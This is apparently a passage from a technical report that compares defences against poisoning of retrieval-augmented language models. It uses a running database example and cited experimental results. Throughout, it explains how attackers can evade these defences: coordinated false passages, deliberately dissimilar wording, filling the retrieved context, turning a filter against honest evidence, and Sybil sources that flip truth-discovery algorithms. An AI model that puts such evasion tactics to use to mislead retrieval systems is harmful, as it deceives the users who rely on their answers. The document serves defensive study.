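"The company has moved its database to MongoDB" and "The company has now moved its database to MongoDB" share eight of their nine distinct words, an overlap of 0.89. "Engineers switched the firm from PostgreSQL to MongoDB" means much the same as the first sentence, but the two share only three of their thirteen distinct words, an overlap of 0.23.

Cosine similarity compares the passages' vectors instead, so it can recognise a claim in different words. For vectors *u* and *v* it is

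cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1.

Lee and Kim tried both measures on groups of six injected passages written for 500 questions. A Jaccard filter with a threshold of 0.60 caught every group of near-copies and none of the differently worded groups. The second result is partly due to how they generated the differently worded groups, since they limited word overlap and the average overlap was only 0.27. But an attacker can easily adopt the same limit.

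The cosine filter also caught all the near-copies, and its results on differently worded groups depended on the threshold.

| Cosine threshold | Differently worded groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

A threshold of 0.95 is a worse compromise than it looks, because the rates in the last column are per pair and five passages on one topic form ten pairs. If each pair had an independent 1.8% chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag at least one pair in about 17% of such sets. At 0.90, the figure would be about 72%.

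Deleting an honest near-duplicate usually does little harm, since the other copy remains. But deduplication also does little to weaken a coalition, because one false passage still gets through, and in the controlled test described earlier the first false passage caused most of the damage. When Li and colleagues tried cosine deduplication on their attack, it barely reduced the success rate.

### Scanning the whole store for groups

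A defender can instead treat an unusually tight group as suspicious and delete all of it. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the whole store before anyone asks a question. It links each document to its nearest neighbours, then cuts every link whose similarity is not well above average. The cut-off is *μ* + *zσ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of link similarities and *z* sets the strictness. It then flags any group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another.

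On HotpotQA, removing the flagged documents cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 6%. The scan also removed some honest documents, but this had little effect on the answers because other documents contained the same information.

Attackers can largely evade the scan by using fewer or less similar documents. Jin and colleagues found that this makes the attack less successful, but the loss may not be large. Two documents can't form a group of three, and in Li and colleagues' controlled test, two injected passages succeeded almost as often as three. The two studies used different attacks, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

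CleanBase also requires access to the whole store, which a chatbot that searches the live web doesn't have.

### How CoordGuard works

Li and colleagues designed CoordGuard to examine only the passages retrieved for a question. In the earlier example, these were three web pages that name MongoDB, with invented relevance scores of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.81, and two engineers' notes that name PostgreSQL, with scores of 0.83 and 0.77. The similarities, also invented, are 0.95 between any two web pages, 0.82 between the two notes, and 0.78 between a web page and a note.

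First, CoordGuard weights the similarity of each pair by the relevance of its less relevant member:

*W*<sub>ij</sub> = *S*<sub>ij</sub> · min(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *S*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of passages *i* and *j*, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the relevance of passage *i* to the question. The weighting keeps a group of very similar passages about another subject from standing out.

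The typical size of *W* varies from question to question, so the next step rescales it:

*Z*<sub>ij</sub> = (*W*<sub>ij</sub> − median) / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the values' distances from their median. A coalition's few extreme pairs hardly change the median or the MAD. In the example, the median is 0.640 and the MAD is 0.039.

| Pair | Similarity | Lower relevance | *W* | *Z* |
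|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second web pages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.817 | 4.5 |
| Third web page and either of the others | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.770 | 3.3 |
| First note and any web page | 0.78 | 0.81 or 0.83 | 0.632 or 0.647 | −0.2 or 0.2 |
| The two notes | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.631 | −0.2 |
| Second note and any web page | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.601 | −1.0 |

CoordGuard then links every pair with a *Z* above 1. Passages connected by links, directly or through other passages, form a group. Here, the three web pages form the only group. If no pair had scored above 1, all five passages would have gone to the reader.

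Each group of *n* passages gets a score:

score = average similarity × average relevance × ln(1 + *n*)

The web pages score 0.95 × 0.85 × ln 4, or about 1.12. CoordGuard removes the group with the highest score, here the web pages, so the reader sees only the two engineers' notes and can answer "PostgreSQL".

The exact scoring formula does not matter much. In a test on Natural Questions, removing the highest-scoring group left the attack succeeding on 13.8% of exposed questions, and removing the largest group left it at 14.4%. Deleting the same number of passages at random left it at 46.9%, so the benefit comes from which passages CoordGuard deletes.

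### What the filter gains and costs

When CoordGuard removed the top group from every set of passages that had one, attack success on exposed questions fell from 57.6% to 16.7%. Accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%, a loss of about two fifths of the system's correct answers.

CoordGuard removed something for about 90% of ordinary questions, and on average it removed nearly half the passages. The normalisation makes this almost inevitable. By definition, about half the pairs lie at least one MAD from the median, so unless the values are skewed, about a quarter lie at least one MAD above it. CoordGuard will therefore find a pair to link in nearly every set of five passages, even when an attacker planted none of them.

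A calibrated version intervenes less often. The defender first runs CoordGuard on questions with no injected passages and records the scores. The filter then acts only when a group scores higher than, say, 80% of those. With this threshold, attack success was 33.1% and clean accuracy 31.5%, a loss too small to distinguish from chance. (The calibrated version also used a different embedding model, Contriever instead of e5.)

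The better version depends on how often attacks happen. If a planted answer is no more harmful than losing a correct one, then by these figures the calibrated version is worth using once attackers target more than about 5% of questions, and removing every top group is better only above about 44%. If a planted answer does ten times the harm, the 44% threshold drops to about 7%.

Preventing the planted answer is also easier than restoring the correct one. CoordGuard's strict version gave the correct answer to 21.0% of the questions on which the undefended system had given the planted answer, and some other wrong answer to 60.8%. Replacing the deleted passages with other relevant ones raised the share of correct answers to 40.2%, but the replacements came from a source the attacker had not reached. When Li and colleagues forced the deleted passages back in as replacements, the attack succeeded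 75.9% of the time.

### Other defences under the same attack

Li and colleagues tested four other structure-based defences against their attack. The table gives the results for two, TrustRAG and BiRD. Li and colleagues designed CoordGuard, so they had an interest in the outcome, and they had to adapt the other methods to their own set-up.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success on exposed questions |
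|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| BiRD | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| CoordGuard, always removing | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, calibrated | 31.5% | 33.1% |

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same idea as CoordGuard. Its first stage divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and looks for a suspiciously dense one. It also checks word overlap to avoid deleting a cluster that mixes one false passage with genuine ones. In the second stage, the language model generates information about the question from its training alone, then uses it to resolve conflicts among the remaining passages.

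Against a single injected passage, most of the protection comes from the second stage. In a test by Zhou and colleagues on Natural Questions with Mistral-Nemo-12B, attack success fell from 51% to 40% with clustering alone and to 11% with both stages. But a model can't check a passage against knowledge it doesn't have, and deleting passages is harmful when they contain the only evidence. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports a test on NeoQA, a dataset about fictional events that no model could know from training. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%.

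BiRD, by Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), uses each retrieved document as a new search query and compares the resulting ranking with the original one.

 An injected document resembles both the question and the rest of its coalition, so the two lists tend to agree. BiRD measures the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation *ρ*, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and scores each document as

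relevance / (1 − *ρ*)

A document with a relevance of 0.8 scores 4 if *ρ* is 0.8 but 1 if *ρ* is 0.2. BiRD deletes documents that score above a threshold, normally 2.5. In one of Gao and colleagues' own tests, with Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 89% to 16%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 77% to 62%.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, BiRD does about as well as CoordGuard when both filter aggressively, but worse when the defender wants to keep more correct answers. At a clean accuracy of roughly 30%, the attack succeeded 47.9% of the time against BiRD and between 27% and 30% of the time against CoordGuard.

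### Why keeping the most coherent group can fail

Some defences treat agreement among passages as a sign of reliability. In the worked example, the web pages have a similarity of 0.95 with one another, and the engineers' notes only 0.82. A filter that splits the passages into these two groups and keeps the more coherent one will therefore keep the coalition's web pages and delete the engineers' honest notes.

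Li and colleagues implemented SeCon-RAG as a filter that keeps the most coherent group of documents. On one of their four random seeds, the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time against this filter, compared with 15.3% against CoordGuard. The original *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead removes documents that lie too close to the centre of a cluster, but only if a second check of their meaning also flags them. The 40.7% is therefore good evidence against keeping the most coherent group, but weaker evidence against SeCon-RAG as published.

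*GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) has a related weakness. It links the retrieved documents by similarity and passes part of each document's score to its neighbours, as Google's PageRank does with web pages, which favours well-connected documents over isolated ones. This works if the false document resembles the question but not the honest documents, and Zheng and colleagues tested it with one injected document per question. One version cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions from 55.7% to 3%.

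Three injected passages can raise one another's scores, so they are not isolated. On the same seed as the SeCon-RAG test, the attack succeeded 24.5% of the time when GRADA ranked passages only by their connections and 35.2% of the time when it ranked them only by relevance.

### Honest passages cluster too

Suppose the company really had moved to MongoDB, three engineers had written the notes saying so, and the two PostgreSQL notes were out of date. The similarities could be the same as in the worked example, and CoordGuard would then delete the correct notes.

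In 80% of the Natural Questions cases where CoordGuard made the answer worse, the group of passages it removed was the supporting evidence, all from a single source. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1% of these cases, so deduplicating first wouldn't help much. On HotpotQA, the strict version of CoordGuard cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9%. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points, perhaps because the evidence for those questions is spread over several documents.

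Changing the embedding model doesn't remove the overlap. Li and colleagues tried seven models and found that a randomly chosen attacked question scored higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one 66 to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Detectors that don't use embeddings have the same difficulty. The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for words that recur across the retrieved passages and strongly influence the model's answer. It raised a false alarm on 13% of ordinary honest sets, but on 39% when at least three honest passages directly supported the correct answer. The second figure comes from only 17 sets, each tested with three models, so it is imprecise.

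### One false passage, or five

CoordGuard removes only groups of two or more passages, so it leaves a lone false passage in place unless that passage is similar enough to an honest one for the two to be linked. Li and colleagues also ran their controlled test with the filter on.

| Injected passages read | Attack success without CoordGuard | With CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
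| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

The filter more than halved the success even of attacks that used only one passage, so it must have removed many of these passages, presumably because they resembled honest passages on the same subject. Still, an attacker who knows that CoordGuard is running does better with one passage in the top five than with three.

CoordGuard is also weaker when the attacker's passages fill the whole context. When the attacker injected five passages and the system retrieved five, the attack succeeded 38.3% of the time, about twice the rate with three injected passages. CoordGuard judges similarity relative to the other retrieved passages, so it has little to compare against when nearly all are false.

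Retrieving more passages gives CoordGuard a better basis for comparison. With twenty passages, attack success fell to 10.3%, but CoordGuard deleted an average of 15.8 passages per question, and clean accuracy fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

### Attackers who know about the filter

Li and colleagues also tested several attacks that might make a coalition harder to recognise. Rewording the passages didn't help the attacker, and attacks succeeded against the strict filter 12.0% of the time. Supplying different evidence for the same false answer made the attack stronger on an undefended system but not against CoordGuard, where it succeeded 14.4% of the time. The passages still concerned the same subject and matched the question, which are the properties CoordGuard measures.

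Passages written to be less alike did better, succeeding 29.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% with no defence. In another test, the attacker chose among candidate passages to lower CoordGuard's score, but this raised the success rate only from 18.0% to 21.9%. The calibrated version was more vulnerable when its threshold was high. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of honest scores, the same method cut the share of attacked questions on which the filter acted from 33% to 13%, and the attack succeeded 50.5% of the time.

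These attackers selected from passages a language model had already written. None of them optimised the text against the complete defended system, which a determined adaptive attacker would try to do.

Li and colleagues also did not test an attacker who uses the filter to remove genuine evidence. Such an attacker could add passages that closely resemble the engineers' notes, so that CoordGuard links them to the notes and deletes the whole group as suspicious. The added passages would not need to contain any false claims.

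## Does isolating passages and voting on the answers stop it?

A filter that deletes a suspicious group of passages may also delete true ones. The alternative is to keep every passage but limit how much each one can affect the final answer. In an isolate-then-aggregate system, the reader answers the question from one passage at a time, instead of reading them all in one prompt, and a fixed rule combines the answers. One false passage can then corrupt only one of the *k* answers.

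*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach with a defence called RobustRAG. It comes with a certificate, a proof that for certain questions an attacker who injects a given number of passages cannot change the outcome, whatever those passages contain.

### Counting keywords

A simple vote works when the answers come from a fixed list, as in a multiple-choice test. Free text is harder, because "PostgreSQL" and "The company runs PostgreSQL" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. The reader answers the question from each passage separately or returns "I don't know". The program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and keeps those with a high enough count. The reader then answers the question again using only the surviving keywords.

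If *n* answers are something other than "I don't know", a keyword has to appear in at least

min(*αn*, *β*)

of them, where the defender chooses the share *α* and the fixed number *β*. Suppose *α* is one half and *β* is too large to matter. A programmer asks which database the company uses, and the retriever returns ten passages, two of them injected pages that name MongoDB. Of the eight honest passages, five name PostgreSQL, one out-of-date note names MySQL, and two don't mention a database. That makes eight usable answers, so the threshold is four.

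If the attacker gets six pages into the top ten, only the four highest-ranked honest passages remain. Even if all four name PostgreSQL, it loses the vote.

| Injected passages | Threshold | PostgreSQL | MongoDB | MySQL | Keyword kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | PostgreSQL |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 | MongoDB |

With six injected pages, the rule removes the correct answer before the reader gets the final prompt.

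### What the certificate proves

Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole system and can give the injected passages any content and any rank. If two of the top ten passages are injected, the attacker still can't change the other eight. The certification procedure runs the reader on those eight and works out every result that two unknown answers could produce.

The attacker can change whether a keyword survives only if it is below the threshold and two more mentions would be enough to reach it. The procedure tries every combination of these keywords and records the worst final answer. If there are more than about fifteen of them, it certifies nothing.

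In the example with two injected pages, none are in between. The attacker could bring MySQL to three mentions or a new name to two, but both fall short of four. If the injected passages give no answer, the threshold drops to three, but MySQL then has only one mention. PostgreSQL survives in every case, so the certificate holds.

For a simple vote, the condition fits on one line. If *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the remaining honest passages, and the attacker injects *k*′ passages, the leading answer is safe if

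*v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub> > *k*′

The lead is 4 with either two injected passages (5 − 1) or six (4 − 0), but it exceeds the number of injected passages only in the first case. Even when every honest passage gives the same answer, the condition requires *k* − *k*′ > *k*′, so voting works only if the attacker holds fewer than half the places. At *k* = 10, it can withstand at most four injected passages.

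On RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. It certified a correct answer for 38% of questions. The others had no such guarantee, though they weren't necessarily vulnerable. RobustRAG cut the success rate of actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, from over 90% to about 10%.

These experiments mostly test small attacks, typically one injected passage among ten. Xiang and colleagues say the problem is only solvable when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, so the defence wasn't built for attacks where malicious passages are the majority. The certificate is a laboratory measurement that starts from passages known to be honest, so a live system can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

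### The price of reading one passage at a time

Isolation prevents the reader from combining information across passages. If one document names the team that runs a service and another names the database that team uses, neither is enough on its own to answer which database the service's team uses. RobustRAG can group neighbouring passages so that they are read together, but larger groups mean fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of two produce five votes, and two injected passages in different groups corrupt two of them.

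Keywords also suit short answers better than long ones. For longer texts, RobustRAG has a second rule that works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model predicts the next token separately from each passage, and the program adds up each token's probabilities. No probability exceeds 1, so one injected passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. When the top two totals are too close, the program uses the token the model chooses without any passages.

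### Finding the largest group that agrees

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the isolated answers but uses them only to choose passages. A separate model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. If the probability is at least 0.5, the program links the two passages in a contradiction graph. It then looks for the maximum independent set, the largest set of passages with no links between them. The reader model gets the full text of those passages in a single prompt, which preserves more information than keywords do.

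When several sets are equally large, ReliabilityRAG selects the one with the higher-ranked passages. In Shen and colleagues' example, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie, and ReliabilityRAG selects {1, 2, 3} because passage 3 ranks above passage 5.

In the earlier retrieval example, MongoDB pages hold places 1, 2 and 4, and PostgreSQL notes hold places 3 and 5. Every page contradicts every note, so the maximum independent set is the three injected MongoDB pages. Without the fourth-ranked page, two pages would tie with two notes, and the tie-break would still choose the pages because they rank higher.

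ReliabilityRAG assumes that rank indicates reliability. This is plausible for a search engine whose operators have spent two decades fighting manipulation, and Shen and colleagues designed the method with web search in mind. In a store searched by vector similarity, though, rank indicates only how well a passage matches the question, and the attacker wrote the pages to match it.

The theoretical guarantee has two versions. If the contradiction model never makes a mistake, the maximum independent set contains exactly the honest passages whenever the attacker controls fewer than half. The more realistic version allows mistakes but limits the attacker to a fifth of the passages, or two out of ten. Let *h* be the number of honest passages, *ε*<sub>1</sub> the chance of wrongly finding a contradiction between two honest answers, and *ε*<sub>2</sub> the chance of missing one between an honest and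 a malicious answer. The theorem requires

*ε*<sub>1</sub> < *c*/*h* and *ε*<sub>2</sub> < ((1 − *c*)*h* − 1)/((1 + *δ*)e*h*)

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 0.5, *δ* is a constant between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. The probability that the chosen set contains no malicious passage then approaches 1 as *k* grows.

With ten passages, two of them injected, and *c* = 0.25, the theorem requires the contradiction model to wrongly link fewer than 3.1% of honest pairs and miss fewer than 23% of real contradictions. The model Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests use other kinds of sentences and count other errors too, so they don't show whether the model meets the two limits, but they give little reason to assume it does. The theorem also applies only when *k* is "large enough", so it gives no definite probability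 at *k* = 10.

In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues corrupted one passage out of ten and measured accuracy instead of attack success. The figures below are for Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, using a corrupted passage that contained hidden instructions. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for passages containing false claims.

| Defence | No attack | Attack in first place | Attack in tenth place |
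|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG keeps almost all of its accuracy when there is no attack and most of it under attack. The difference from RobustRAG was larger for long answers. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote short biographies, a judge model gave RobustRAG 56 out of 100 and ReliabilityRAG 73, about the same as the undefended system.

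Shen and colleagues also ran a test that seems closer to padding, in which they corrupted up to 40% of the top fifty passages. Checking every possible set of passages is too slow for long lists, so they used a second version of ReliabilityRAG that draws twenty random samples of two passages each from the fifty, favouring higher-ranked passages. Its accuracy held up much better than RobustRAG's.

However, the corrupted passages were the lowest-ranked ones. Under the default settings, each passage has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so the bottom twenty together have less than 4% of the weight, and only about 7% of the samples include any of them. The top five have 41% of the weight, so an attacker who held only those places would have a passage in about 65% of the samples.

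### Voting on combinations of passages

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines passages before the language model answers, instead of comparing separate answers. It forms every possible subset of, say, three passages from the eight retrieved and represents each subset as a vector. It measures the angles between these vectors and picks the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of all the subsets. It then averages the vectors of that subset's three passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the average to the language model.

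The method relies on most subsets being free of injected passages. With *K* retrieved passages, *ε* of them injected, and subsets of size *n*, this requires

C(*K* − *ε*, *n*) > ½ C(*K*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Eight passages form 56 subsets of three. One injected passage leaves 35 of them clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. At these settings, the guarantee therefore covers just one injected passage.

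The guarantee also applies only to the averaged vector, not the answer. Tan and colleagues prove that an attack within the limit can't turn the vector by more than a certain angle. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack, the average bound was 1.23, which is about 70 degrees if the unit is radians, as the definition implies. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a similarity of zero, so a 70-degree bound still permits a large change in meaning.

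The proof that the chosen subset is clean also assumes that subsets with an injected passage are measurably separated from clean ones. Tan and colleagues say in their threat model that they don't assume strict separation, but they call the condition necessary in their appendix. An adaptive attacker would try to violate that condition by writing false passages that resemble honest ones.

The measured results are much better than the guarantee suggests. The table shows the effect of one injected passage among eight, using Mistral-7B on Natural Questions.

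| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |

RobustRAG gave more correct answers here, while PRA-RAG gave fewer planted answers and took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27. How much it reduced accuracy when there was no attack depended on the model. With Vicuna-7B, that accuracy fell from 67% to 53%.

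PRA-RAG also worked somewhat beyond its limit. In one test, four of the twenty retrieved passages (20%) were injected, whereas the condition allows three with subsets of three and two with subsets of four or five. Attack success stayed at 3% or below on all three datasets, but the attacker used an existing method and did not try to get past PRA-RAG.

### Splitting documents before retrieval

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that acts earlier, on the retriever. It argues that RobustRAG needs many honest documents that each answer the question alone, and that running a large model once per document is too expensive. RAGPart splits every document into fragments, encodes each one and averages the vectors within different combinations of fragments. Each combination gives its own list of top documents, and RAGPart keeps the documents that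 appear on the most lists.

Averaging dilutes a short piece of text that an attacker inserts to attract the retriever. In the experiments, the attacker added such text to documents irrelevant to the question. A padding entry is different because the whole page is about the question. If every fragment of a MongoDB page discusses the company's database, splitting the page does not dilute that content.

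RAGPart normally has no formal guarantee. The technique it adapts has one when fewer than (*N* − 1)/2 of *N* fragments are malicious, but only if the vote selects a single winner. RAGPart selects several documents, so a malicious one can get in without ranking first on any list. Retrieving just one document would restore the guarantee, but Pathmanathan and colleagues say it could greatly reduce usefulness. Even then, the limit would apply to fragments within a document, not to the number of documents an attacker adds.

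They report that RAGPart consistently reduced attack success across two datasets, four attacks and four retrievers. They count an attack as successful if the retriever returns at least one malicious document, whether or not the reader gives a wrong answer, so their success rates aren't comparable with the others in this section.

### What happens when the false passages agree

Most of these experiments used a single injected passage, which is the easiest case for voting to handle. Li and colleagues tested voting against three coordinated passages competing for five places. The reader gave a short answer from each passage, and the most common answer won.

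In this set-up, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG are the same method. Two short answers contradict each other whenever they differ, so the largest set without contradictions is the largest group with the same answer. The two gave identical results on every question. The full methods may still differ, because this set-up leaves out RobustRAG's keywords and ReliabilityRAG's graded judgements of longer answers.

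| Injected passages among the five | Attack success with voting | What honest answers need for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% | A lead of at least two votes |
| 2 | 51.9% | All three agree |
| 3 | 59.1% | Impossible |

Across all exposed questions, voting reduced the attack's success rate only from 57.6% to 51.2%. It also reduced clean accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%, a loss of about a third of the correct answers.

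The last column applies the vote condition from above and shows why these results don't contradict the certificates. A certificate covers a question only if the honest answers have a large enough lead, which is impossible when three of the five passages are injected. When two are injected, all three honest passages have to give the same answer for the certificate to apply. For many questions they probably didn't, since the undefended system answered only a third of the questions correctly before the attack. If the three honest passages produce one correct answer, one wrong answer and one "I don't know", two matching false answers win without a majority.

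The questions in each row also differ, so some of the increase from 22.8% to 59.1% could be due to harder questions. But a second experiment showed a similar pattern. When the injected passages had to compete with the whole corpus, all three reached the reader less often, and attack success with voting fell to 41.7%, compared with 51.3% for the undefended system.

On HotpotQA, voting didn't reduce the attack's success rate, which was 75.1% on exposed questions with RobustRAG and 73.5% without it. These questions draw on multiple documents, so a genuine passage often can't answer one alone, whereas the attacker writes the whole false answer into a single injected passage. When passages are isolated, the injected ones may therefore be the only ones that produce answers to vote on.

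### The same limit in forecasting

Lu and Zhang tested isolation on their news-based forecaster. The system made one forecast from each article it kept, plus one without any article, and took the median. The table shows the share of forecasts below 50% that the false articles moved above 50%.

| False articles added | No defence | Isolation and median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 18% |
| 5 | 74% | 52% |

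Rerunning the undefended forecaster with a different random seed moved about 12% of forecasts across the 50% line, so the defence almost cancelled out a single false article. It was much less effective against five. The system typically took the median of about seven forecasts, each based on one article, so if all five false articles were used, they controlled the result. The median's breakdown point of 50% therefore applies to the forecasts the system combines, not to the millions of articles in the store.

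In this case, isolation improved performance when there was no attack. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to 0.222 (lower is better) because the original forecaster tended to raise its estimate whenever it read more articles. How much isolation hurts performance therefore depends on what the system gains from reading articles together.

### Does retrieving more passages help?

If the number of injected passages stays the same, voting is far more effective when the system retrieves more passages (a larger *k*). When three of twenty passages were injected, Li and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 20.5% of the time against RobustRAG and 51.7% of the time against an undefended system. These figures come from a single run, but the effect makes sense because three matching answers can easily be the largest group among five, but less easily among twenty.

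The guarantees also allow more injected passages as *k* grows. The table gives the largest number each one allows. The figures for a simple vote assume that every legitimate passage leads to the same answer, and those for ReliabilityRAG assume that the contradiction model's errors stay within the theorem's limits.

| Passages retrieved | Simple vote | ReliabilityRAG, with errors | PRA-RAG, subsets of three |
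|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 50 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

All of these limits are roughly fixed shares of *k*, so raising *k* doesn't help against an attacker who can add passages in the same proportion. It also makes the defences harder to run. RobustRAG needs another run of the reader for every extra passage or group, and ReliabilityRAG's theorem holds only if the rate of false contradictions falls as the number of honest passages grows. With twenty passages, four of them injected, and *c* still at 0.25, the contradiction model must wrongly flag fewer than 1.6% of pairs of honest passages, half the rate allowed with ten passages.

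Xiang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both argue that an attacker is unlikely to control many of the top results in web search. That is reasonable for a subject that many reliable pages cover, but much less so for an agent's memory that stores any page the agent reads, or for a question that few legitimate documents answer.

The database example shows how this limits the benefit of a larger *k*. When the retriever returns five passages, three MongoDB pages outvote two engineers' notes. Raising *k* to seven brings in the two configuration files, and PostgreSQL wins by four votes to three, provided the reader can tell from the files which database they configure. The attacker then adds two more pages that rank equally well. At *k* = 9, MongoDB wins by five votes to four, and no larger *k* can reverse the result because the store has no fifth honest record.

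## Can a system learn which sources to trust from their agreement?

A simple vote gives every source the same weight, whether it has been right for years or appeared this morning. Truth discovery is a family of algorithms that estimate the true answers and the reliability of the sources together, so that reliable sources get more weight. The algorithms infer reliability from the pattern of agreement among the sources, so nobody has to label the good ones in advance.

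The algorithm starts by giving every source the same weight and choosing the best-supported answer to each question. It then reweights each source by how often that source gave the chosen answers, and chooses again with the new weights. It repeats the reweighting and choosing until the results stop changing.

Suppose three engineers have each answered ten questions about the company's systems. Each made one mistake, on different questions, and all three correctly named PostgreSQL as the database. The attacker's Sybil identities answer only the database question, and all say MongoDB. The system sets each source's new weight to the share of its answers that match the ones the system chose.

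| | Two Sybils | Four Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| First round, PostgreSQL against MongoDB | 3 to 2 | 3 to 4 |
| New weight of each engineer | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| New weight of each Sybil | 0 | 1 |
| Second round, PostgreSQL against MongoDB | 2.7 to 0 | 2.4 to 4 |

The loop strengthens whichever side is ahead at the start. With two Sybils, it removes their influence entirely, as intended. With four, MongoDB wins the first round, so the Sybils have a perfect record and the engineers lose weight for naming the right database. Further rounds change nothing in either case.

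The same thing can happen without an attacker. If the company really had moved to MongoDB and only one engineer had noticed, the loop would reduce that engineer's weight even though the engineer was right.

### How four algorithms set the weights

TruthFinder, published in 2007, scores an answer with the noisy-OR rule described earlier. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava point out in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) that this rule ignores the sources that support other answers. The rule also produces overconfident scores, which TruthFinder tries to correct with a fixed dampening factor.

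ACCU, from *Integrating Conflicting Data*, uses the Bayesian weight described earlier, which depends on a source's accuracy. The designer doesn't need to know that accuracy in advance, because ACCU estimates it as the average probability that the source's answers are true and updates the estimate in every round.

CRH (2014) chooses the answers and the source weights together to minimise the weighted disagreement between the sources' claims and the chosen answers. A source's weight depends on the logarithm of its share of the total disagreement. CATD (2014) is designed for sources that have made few claims. It uses a statistical confidence bound, so a source with one correct answer is trusted less than one with a hundred.

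CATD's caution should help against the Sybils in the example, because their perfect record consists of a single answer. But *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* argues that a coalition's total weight under CATD still grows in proportion to its size, and that a large enough coalition can flip the answer under any of the four algorithms.

### Ten Sybils per book

*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, a preprint by four independent researchers, also tests this argument. The researchers built a competing system called KNDB, which ranks entries by the kind of source they come from. They implemented the four algorithms from the published equations and used the default settings. On honest data, their versions came within 0.3 percentage points of results in an earlier survey.

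One test used author listings from 895 bookshops. The researchers added Sybils that all named the same wrong author for each of 100 books whose correct authors were known. The table shows the share of those books for which each algorithm still chose the right author.

| Sybils per book | CRH | CATD | ACCU | TruthFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.550 | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.550 | 0.530 | 0.470 |
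| 5 | 0.590 | 0.420 | 0.290 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 0.230 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.010 |

The algorithms lost accuracy because the false sources agreed with each other, not because there was more false data. When each false source named a different wrong author, all four algorithms were as accurate with ten false sources per book as with one.

The preprint offers a formula for the point of collapse. Let *h*<sub>top</sub> be the largest number of honest sources that give the correct answer in the same form. (The form matters because the algorithms treat "O'Leary, Timothy J." and "Timothy J O'Leary" as different answers, which splits the honest vote.) The number of Sybils needed to flip the answer is then roughly

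*k*<sub>flip</sub> ≈ *ρ* · *h*<sub>top</sub>

where *ρ* depends on the algorithm but is close to 1 for all four. The median book had an *h*<sub>top</sub> of 4, so the preprint predicted a collapse at three to five Sybils.

The steepest falls came somewhere between three and ten. The researchers didn't test any number between five and ten, so the results support the threshold's rough size but not the preprint's claim that it is accurate to within 20%.

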